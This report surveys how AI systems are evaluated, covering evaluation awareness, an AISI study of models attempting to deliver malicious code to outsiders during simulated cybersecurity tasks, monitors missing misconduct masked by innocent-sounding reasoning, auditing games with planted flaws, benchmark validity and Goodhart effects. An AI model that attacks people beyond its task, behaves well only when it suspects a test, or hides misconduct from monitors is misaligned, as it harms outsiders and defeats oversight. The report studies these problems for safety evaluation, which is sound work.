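If models do reason this way, incident counts will miss some misconduct. Anthropic uses automated monitors to search its models' work for bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of these monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident at Anthropic, because the model's reasoning gave an innocent explanation for it.

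### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes while it works. This gives a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for, or show it two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which looks more real. Ahlqvist and colleagues consider the transcript comparison closer to an upper bound, because a model looking for signs of a test may spot some it would have missed while working.

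The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the test looks more real. It would be 50% if the model could not tell the two apart. Ahlqvist and colleagues found higher rates for their more realistic audits than for ordinary Petri audits. The rate rose from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 very rarely wrote that it might be in a test, but it could almost always pick out the test when asked to compare transcripts. Anyone relying only on its written reasoning would have badly underestimated its ability to recognise tests.

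AISI's investigation shows how this affects measured misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
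| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two models with a rate of 0% had different reasons for not attacking. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to fail, so it might attack in an easier setting or if it were more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would break the rules or hurt someone, which looks much more like alignment.

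Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the newer Anthropic models' better behaviour to better alignment, because those models showed awareness of being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and identified one in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

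The earlier formula for measured misbehaviour, *m* = *r* × (1 − *q*), shows roughly how much of the improvement test awareness could explain. Suppose Mythos 5.1 would attack in 60% of runs when it did not recognise a test, the same rate as Mythos 5 overall. To bring the measured rate down to 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test and hold back in 99.5% of runs. If it did so in only 90%, testers would still see attacks in 6%. So some of the improvement was probably real, unless the model recognised almost every test. Near-complete recognition is possible, though, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and even a vague suspicion might make it cautious.

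Being able to recognise a test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs. If it had behaved well in every run it could identify as an alignment test, it would have attacked in at most 55%.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may instead behave worse, doing things it wouldn't do to real people. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than it would be on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat misconduct in simulations as important evidence. Mythos 5's targets in the July incident were real, although it had described them as simulated.

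### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Companies combine indicators like these to argue that their models are safe to use. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects everything they do. It expected little harm from the misalignment it knew about, and thought safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. One limit it listed for this argument was that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

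METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not change any of its own conclusions.

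How reassuring such a report should be depends on how often the company's checks would miss a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes the checks 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%. If a dangerous model would pass 70% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 8%.

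Any part of the argument that relies on limited capability may also soon stop holding, because models are quickly becoming more capable. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The same argument will be weaker for later models unless evidence about alignment and safeguards improves at a similar pace.

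### Should alignment research have a score?

If nobody knows how well these methods detect misalignment, one response is to measure it. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes doing this with *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can count what the auditors miss, which they usually can't do with real models.

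Marks wants AI agents to play the game because they can repeat it many times, while a human auditor who has learned the answer can't start afresh. If an agent found the flaw in 8 of 20 runs with its usual tools and in 14 of 20 with a new one added, that would be evidence that the new tool helps. In early experiments at Anthropic, the most useful additions seemed to be a search of the model's training data and tools for examining its internal workings.

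Marks argues that fields with a shared measure of progress make better use of people's time. Researchers who design AI architectures can check whether a new design predicts text better, and they rarely waste time gaming that measure. Alignment researchers often can't say what would count as progress. Newcomers don't know what to work on, arguments about which methods are promising go unsettled, and a few prominent people decide what is important.

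Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people. He argued that major scientific advances change which problems people think are worth solving, so nobody could have written a benchmark for evolution or relativity beforehand. In his view, uncertainty about what to work on is appropriate when researchers in a field are still confused. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimise proxies that someone else designed.

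Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but said he was proposing a particular metric and that critics should explain what is wrong with it. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. His reply is a fair answer to a blanket objection to measurement, but it leaves open whether auditing games are close enough to the real problem.

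Ryan Greenblatt, who broadly liked the proposal, worried that auditors who improve their scores on today's models may be practising the wrong skills. Current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so auditors can often expose those aims just by testing the models' behaviour. He doesn't expect that to work on the systems he is most worried about. Fabien Roger, another researcher, doubted that small improvements in the score matter much. He expects most methods to succeed either almost always or almost never on a given flaw, so he puts more value on building difficult test models than on raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%.

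Marks acknowledged that when he wrote, there was only one high-quality model for open-ended audits, and building it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work. He estimated that a similar one could by then be built in 1.5 to 3 months. One model with one planted flaw can't represent the many ways a real model might be misaligned, and methods could improve at finding planted flaws without getting better at finding natural ones.

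Marks proposes to remedy this by including models that developers have already released and seeing whether auditors can find the problems that users later discovered. Mythos 5 would be a good candidate. Auditors who knew nothing about the July incident could examine the model and predict what it would do on a long, difficult task. If they failed to predict that it might attack outsiders, that would be strong evidence against their methods. If they did predict it, the result would be encouraging, but it would not show how many problems users and auditors have both missed.

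## How indicators are chosen and validated

An auditing game's score, like any other indicator's, may not reflect what people want to know. Choosing an indicator carefully makes its scores more likely to do so, and researchers can check this by comparing the scores with other evidence.

### Choosing what to measure

A good milestone meets four conditions. Observers can agree on whether AI has reached it, and it matters for the question they are asking. It involves the ability itself rather than a stand-in, and there is no cheap way to reach it without that ability. Some milestones that sound reasonable fail one of these conditions:

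| Condition | A milestone that fails it | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | AI writes a good novel | Critics disagree about what is good, and a book can sell well for other reasons |
| Relevant | AI beats the champion at one more board game | A known method may work for the new game too, so the win is little evidence of new abilities |
| Direct | AI passes the bar exam | A person who passes can usually also keep track of a case and stick to the facts, but a model that has read enough legal text may pass without those skills |
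| No cheap solutions | AI writes a book that somebody publishes | In 1984 a publisher brought out a book of odd prose by a program called Racter, mainly because a computer had written it |

A milestone can meet all four conditions and still become misleading because AI changes what it measures. Suppose researchers track the share of open bug reports in public software projects that AI can fix to the maintainers' satisfaction. If AI can fix 60 of every 100 new bugs, developers will use it to fix those 60, and the bugs that stay open will mostly be the 40 it can't fix. Its success rate on a sample of open bugs would then be near zero. Researchers could use a fixed set of old bugs instead, but maintainers can't review every new model's fixes, so automated tests would have to replace their review. The original fixes may also end up in the models' training data.

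Whether a measure is relevant depends on the question behind it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists the questions that guide much of its own work:

| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Can AI do whole jobs? | Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a human's |
| Is AI improving where a large economic effect is likely? | Tests of hacking and of operating a computer |
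| Is the gap between leading and trailing models the same in every field? | Tests in fields that trailing developers may have neglected |
| Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together? | Analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Can AI do AI research? | Research tasks, although realistic ones need a lot of computing power |
| Can AI learn a task by repeating it? | EBR-bench, in which a model plays a long board game again and again |
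| How much does extra thinking time help? | The same tasks with increasing amounts of computing power |
| Does training carry over to unfamiliar tasks? | Puzzles from a game that Epoch AI does not disclose |
| Can AI come up with new ideas? | FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematics problems |

The puzzles have no commercial value, so they would be a poor guide to which jobs AI will change, but they are a good test of whether training carries over, because developers are unlikely to have trained a model on a game they can't identify. EBR-bench also bears on safety, because if a model can get better at a task after its release, developers' pre-release tests don't establish an upper limit on what it may later be able to do.

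### Four checks on a measure

Researchers can check a benchmark's *content validity*, among other things, by asking whether its tasks cover everything important in the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest taken without a calculator. The organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is no evidence that a model can handle large numbers.

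*Convergent validity* means that different measures of the same thing agree. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. Kearns explains this with a latent factor model, in which each score is partly due to a shared ability and partly to features of the particular test:

score = *w* × ability + test-specific part.

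If scores and ability are in standard units and the test-specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their weights *w*. Two tests with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. A much lower correlation would mean that the tests have less in common than their names imply.

Tests can also agree for the wrong reason, so a measure needs *discriminant validity* too, meaning that it does not simply follow measures of something else. Suppose two honesty tests have a correlation of 0.7 across a group of models. If each has a correlation of only 0.2 or 0.3 with a test of general knowledge, they probably share something other than knowledge. But suppose each has a correlation of 0.8 with the knowledge test. Using the standard formula for removing the influence of a third variable, the correlation between the honesty tests falls to

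(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.17.

Almost all of their agreement came from knowledge.

*Predictive validity* means that scores predict results outside the test, such as whether a company can use the code a model writes. It is usually the most useful kind of validity to check for someone making a decision, but checking it is slow or expensive because someone has to wait for the results or pay people to judge them.

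### What two reviews found

Few published benchmarks come with all of this evidence. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

About 53% of the articles gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 35% compared the benchmark with others that measure similar things, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Most articles (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested.

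Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. This matters because many differences between models are small. If two models each answer 200 questions and score 80% and 83%, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, assuming independent results, so the higher score could easily be luck.

The percentages in the review are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish on their own websites.

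Bean and colleagues demonstrated their recommendations on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math word problems. They judged it generally valid for that kind of mathematics, partly because its makers wrote new questions and used a large sample. But solving a word problem also takes reading comprehension, which the score doesn't separate from reasoning. GSM8K has no held-out questions, and models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training.

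In a second review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks in fields such as bias, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks. They worked in batches, and after 160 benchmarks they had stopped finding new kinds of problem, so they examined 50 more to make sure. This method is better for identifying kinds of problem than for estimating how common each one is, and they describe their counts as indicative.

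Content coverage was narrow. In 81% of the 210 benchmarks, researchers tested only for known risks, using triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of published jailbreak prompts. In 68%, they used single exchanges instead of longer conversations. In 79%, they reduced safety to a pass rate or a similar measure. They distinguished degrees of harm in only 36 benchmarks, and gave a principled reason for their scale in only 14 of those.

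A pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the situation comes up in practice. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, failed to refuse 4.9% of test requests for hateful content and 19.4% of those for sexual content, a fourfold difference. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for sexual content were about 42 times as common. The estimated rate of failure in use was therefore 0.007% of all requests for hateful content and 1.15% for sexual content, a difference of about 170 times. (The main table in the paper swaps some figures for sexual and violent content, but the appendix has them the right way round.)

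Weighting an indicator by how many people use a model changes what it measures. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts was 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's. Both models fell below the standard for a good response in 12.5% of cases, but ChatGPT reached 59% of teenagers and Claude only 3%, a ratio of about 20. A health official deciding which company to contact first would want the weighted figure, but it would mislead someone choosing a model for a school, because the estimated harm per conversation was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol.

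### Telling safety apart from capability

Safety benchmarks have a particular problem with discriminant validity, because a more capable model may score better on them without any work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*, a term they use for presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and a test of general knowledge. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varied most across the models. This sum accounted for 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capability score. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for the best one.

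They then calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models, between this score and each safety benchmark. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (5² − 1)), or 80%.

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is not clearly measuring anything different. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In every case a higher score means a safer model:

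| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −50% |
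| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A company that trained a larger model could expect better scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA even if nobody there had worked on safety. It could also expect the model to be more sycophantic.

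A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero. A strong negative correlation doesn't make a benchmark independent of capability either. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, so its ranking of models is, as one would expect, close to the capability ranking reversed. Nobody can present a bigger model's WMDP score as progress in safety, but the score adds little information beyond the capability ranking.

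The formula behind a score can create the problem by itself. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, combines two terms:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

This version assumes that the model gives the same confidence every time. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time and always gives 85% confidence is less well calibrated, but its score is much better, at 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that uses only the first term had a correlation of 20.1%. Researchers could fix the flaw by changing the formula, without writing new questions.

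One objection is that safety may really improve with capability. A model that knows more will make fewer dangerous mistakes, so a valid test of such mistakes would correlate strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capability can improve some safety properties, but they point out that it also makes misuse more dangerous, so overall risk need not fall. They also argue that if a problem will go away as models grow, safety researchers should work on something else.

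The correlation alone doesn't show that a safety test measures only capability. The scores could also rise together because companies work on many areas separately before each release, which is one of two explanations Epoch AI suggests for a similar pattern among capability benchmarks. The models also ranged from very weak to very strong, and a test might track capability over that whole range and still identify the safer of two equally capable models. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing two training methods on the same underlying model, but Ren and colleagues think people rarely limit a popular benchmark to such comparisons. A high correlation is therefore a good reason not to accept a rising score as evidence of safety work, but a weaker reason to discard the test.

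The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier and can change. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness tests once measured something distinct but no longer do, so they recommend repeating the check as training methods change. The MASK honesty benchmark did better on a similar check a year later, because models trained with more computing power did not score higher.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

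Predictive validity is fairly easy to test in programming, because the maintainers of a software project already judge whether other people's code is good enough. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares maintainers' judgement with the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five models released from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. For each change, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it into the project and, if not, gave the main reason.

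The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%, meaning that maintainers accept its changes half as often as the human ones.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the original problem. The gap may help explain why developers in METR's early-2025 trial were slower with AI than without it.

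The human baseline rests on only 47 changes, so sampling error allows a true rate from about 55% to 81%. A raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore correspond to an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a rejected change. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is long out of date. The study shows a gap between automated scores and maintainers' acceptance, but its evidence that the gap was widening is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but among models that were the best of their time the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

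Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one specific change, so they may reject a valid solution that works differently. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found an acceptable change for only one of 27 issues.

### How FrontierCode grades code

If tests alone miss much of what maintainers care about, a benchmark can include their other requirements. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite METR's findings as a reason for building such a benchmark. To build it, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, worked with more than 20 maintainers of well-known projects, who wrote 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They also decided what a solution would need for them to merge it.

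FrontierCode combines several kinds of check:

| Requirement | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change works | Runs tests that the model has not seen |
| It breaks nothing else, and follows formatting rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| The model's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
| The change touches only what it needs to | Limits which files and how many lines may change |
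| The code is readable and fits the project | A language model reviews it against written criteria |

A language model can avoid the excessive strictness that OpenAI describes by adapting the tests to the solution, for example when the solution uses a different function name.

Each requirement is either a *blocker*, without which the maintainer would refuse the change, or a *non-blocker*. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the total weight of the requirements it meets. Suppose a task has two blockers, weighted 40% and 30%, and two non-blockers, weighted 20% and 10%. A solution that misses only the 10% non-blocker scores 90%, while one that misses only the 30% blocker scores zero, although the requirements it meets add up to 70%.

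In one task, a model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere the program printed one. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program printed the right text, so a test of its output could not catch the mistake. The solution still failed a blocker, because if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

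Each task's writer also tested the grading with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, to see if it would pass, and a correct but unusual one, to see if it would fail. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. On FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks, the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3%.

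Cognition also trains its own models, so it has an interest in the results. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% for the new model on FrontierCode 1.1, less than a point behind Claude Fable 5.1. Seven weeks later, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects, and SWE-2 scored 23.9%. Muse Wonder 1.0 fell almost as far, from 47.0% to 24.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, so larger tasks are a simpler explanation for SWE-2's drop than Cognition having tuned it to the old version. Outsiders can't easily investigate further, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data.

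A FrontierCode score is still a prediction of what maintainers would do, based on criteria they wrote in advance. A direct test would repeat METR's study by giving maintainers who did not write the criteria a mix of passing solutions and human code, then counting how many of each they merge. Even perfect criteria would not produce complete agreement, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had already accepted.

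## How a measure fails once people aim at it

A benchmark can pass every validity check and still mislead people once developers choose models by their scores on it. The checks use models that exist at the time, and a strong push for high scores may produce models unlike any of them. Manheim and Garrabrant divide such failures into four forms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together but need different remedies. For example, a longer test reduces the effect of noise but does not stop a company from gaming the rules.

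### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The *regressional* form comes from noise. A score is partly quality and partly luck, so the model with the highest score out of many is usually both good and lucky. Suppose that

score = quality + noise,

where quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and measured from an average of zero. Then

expected quality = score × *V*(quality) / (*V*(quality) + *V*(noise)),

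where *V* is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A model that scores 2 points above average is then, on our best guess, only 1 point above average in quality, and a repeat of the test with new questions would on average give it a score of 1. A longer test that cuts the noise variance to a quarter raises the fraction to 0.8 and the best guess to 1.6.

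Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, because no proxy is exact. It is also the mildest, because expected quality still rises with the score. The top scorer is still the best choice, though probably not as good as it looks. Epoch AI's trend line, which uses only models that set a record on its index, must include some luck of this kind. If luck adds about the same amount every year, the line is too high but its slope is right.

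In the *extremal* form, a relationship that holds for ordinary models breaks down at extreme scores. One cause is a rule that is too simple. Suppose a company's models give answers of 50 to 300 words, and users find the longer ones more helpful. If the company uses length as a proxy for helpfulness and picks a model that writes 3,000-word answers, users will probably like it less.

The measuring instrument may also have a limit. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A benchmark with wrong answers in 5% of its key has a similar limit. Up to 95%, a higher score suggests more ability, but a model that scores 99% must have given many of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it memorised them.

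The *causal* form occurs when somebody acts on the system instead of just selecting from it. Pupils' scores on two tests may agree partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that source of agreement shrinks, and a score on one test predicts the other less well. Similarly, a developer might add a program that puts every answer into the exact format the scorer expects, which would raise scores without adding to the model's knowledge. Even a developer who perfectly understands the link between knowledge and scores can weaken it by acting on it.

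In the *adversarial* form, other people exploit the measure to serve their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story, perhaps untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. A company that pays testers for each flaw they find in a model might similarly receive twenty slightly different reports of the same flaw.

The other party can exploit a measure without changing it. Suppose voters on a leaderboard prefer chatty models regardless of quality, and a company wants people to use models that recommend its products. The company enters chatty models that recommend its own products and terse ones that recommend its rivals'. Its entries show no bias on average, but voters rank the chatty ones highest, so people who choose from the top get models that recommend the company's products.

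### When selecting harder stops helping

The noise in the example above is mild because very large errors are extremely rare. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one in a hundred of the errors that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. Statisticians call such a distribution *light-tailed*. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, very large values are much more common, and selection can have quite different effects.

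For example, suppose that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and consider two tests. The first has normal errors, also with a standard deviation of 1. The second is exact for 999 models in 1,000, but the other one exploits a bug in the scoring program and gets 10 extra points whatever its quality. A company keeps only the models that score above some minimum:

| Minimum score | Average quality with normal errors | Average quality with the rare bug |
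|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With normal errors, a higher minimum always helps. With the rare bug, it helps at first, but above a minimum of about 4, nearly all the models the company keeps exploit the bug, and on average they are no better than a model picked at random.

The usual checks would lead a researcher to recommend the test with the bug, which is the wrong choice. Across all models, the correlation between score and quality is 0.95 on that test and 0.71 on the noisy one. A researcher who compared the two on a few dozen ordinary models would probably never see a model that exploits the bug.

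In this example the error can't exceed 10 points, so a minimum well above 10 would favour quality again. A truly heavy-tailed error has no such ceiling. A very high score can come from fairly large amounts of both quality and error, or from a huge amount of one. The mixture is more likely when the tails are light, but when they are heavy, the score is more likely to come from one huge component, usually whichever has the heavier tail.

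If quality and error are independent and the error is light-tailed, stricter selection keeps raising average quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than quality, the average quality of the selected models eventually falls back to the average for all models, and stricter selection increases only the error.

The main objection to this result is that quality and error are rarely independent. An expert reviewer may judge ordinary research plans well but be fooled by a plan written to manipulate reviewers. The reviewer's error then depends on the plan rather than varying at random.

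When a test's error depends on a model's quality, selection can fail even if large errors are rare. Suppose quality is again normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the test is exact except for models within 1 point of the average, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 or more is then over a million times as likely to come from a model near the average with a large error as from a model whose quality is that high. The test is useless for finding the very best models, even though it is more accurate overall than a test with this error for every model.

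If a score's errors are independent of model quality, selecting on the score yields, at worst, an average model. If errors tend to be largest for bad models, the result can be worse than average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises newer proofs for particular families of distributions in terms of three regimes. In the benign regime, quality has a heavier tail than error, and selection remains useful. In the weak regime, the correlation between score and quality fades to zero among the top scorers. In the strong regime, selecting harder lowers quality, in some cases without limit.

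Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance which regime they are in. To know, they would need the distribution of the error, which is the gap between the score and what they want, and nobody can write down exactly what they want. Maier and colleagues regard the strong regime as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how hard developers optimise it. Not knowing the breaking point is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that the strong regime is the usual one.

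Experiments in small simulated worlds suggest that a decline is common but far from universal. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs to maximise a proxy reward in worlds such as grids with rewards in some squares. The proxies ranged from near-copies of the true reward to almost unrelated ones. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation for the proxy increased.

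Their account is geometric and does not depend on noise. Suppose a developer has up to 10 units of effort to divide between coding (*c*) and clear explanation (*e*). Users' benefit is *c* + 2*e*, but the benchmark score is 2*c* + *e*. Starting from zero effort, the developer always moves in the direction that raises the score fastest, which at first means adding two units of coding for each unit of explanation. When all 10 units are in use, the score is 16.7 and the benefit is 13.3. After that, the developer can raise the score only by moving effort from explanation to coding, which eventually brings the score to 20 but lowers the benefit to 10.

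Score and benefit rise together while there is unused effort, so early results look reassuring. Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. Stopping early sacrifices some reward, and the rule requires an upper limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. That limit is hard to know for real models, as one would expect from Maier and colleagues' argument.

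### Publishing the best of many

A company can inflate its leaderboard score by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best result. Suppose it tests 27 versions that are all equally good. Their scores still differ by chance, and the highest will on average be about two standard errors above the true value, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance error in one score. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. The expected gain is 0.6 standard errors with two versions, 1.5 with ten and 2.2 with fifty.

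Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4 in 2025, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, discovered. They were studying Chatbot Arena, a popular website, now called Arena, where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also useful for ranking chess players:

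chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S*_B − *S*_A)/400)).

Here *S*_A and *S*_B are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes.

Singh and colleagues collected random matches from January to March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. They counted 10 private versions from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43, including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they did not release.

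To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. At the same standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above the average copy, which corresponds to winning only 53% of votes against it. But a gain of that size could move a model up several places in a crowded part of the leaderboard.

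Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. It estimated that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and less as new votes arrive. This is consistent with the 22-point figure if Arena's standard error was about 5 points, which is plausible for a model with more votes.

The dispute was sharper over a simulation in which Singh and colleagues found much larger gains. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this choice determined the result. The paper is now inconsistent, giving about 100 points from testing 10 versions in its summary and about 50 from testing 20 in the main text. Singh and colleagues probably revised the simulation and left one sentence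 unchanged. Either way, luck alone is unlikely to add anything like 100 points.

The technical note's other, more important objection is that real versions of a model differ, and choosing the best of them is not a statistical error. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so voters probably preferred one of them. Arena considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job.

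Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but a model that is really better at pleasing Arena's voters will still score higher. The value of that skill depends on how closely the voters resemble the people who will use the model. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes much long work, and that software developers are overrepresented among its users. One sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A company that picks the version with the highest Arena score picks the one best suited to these voters and their prompts.

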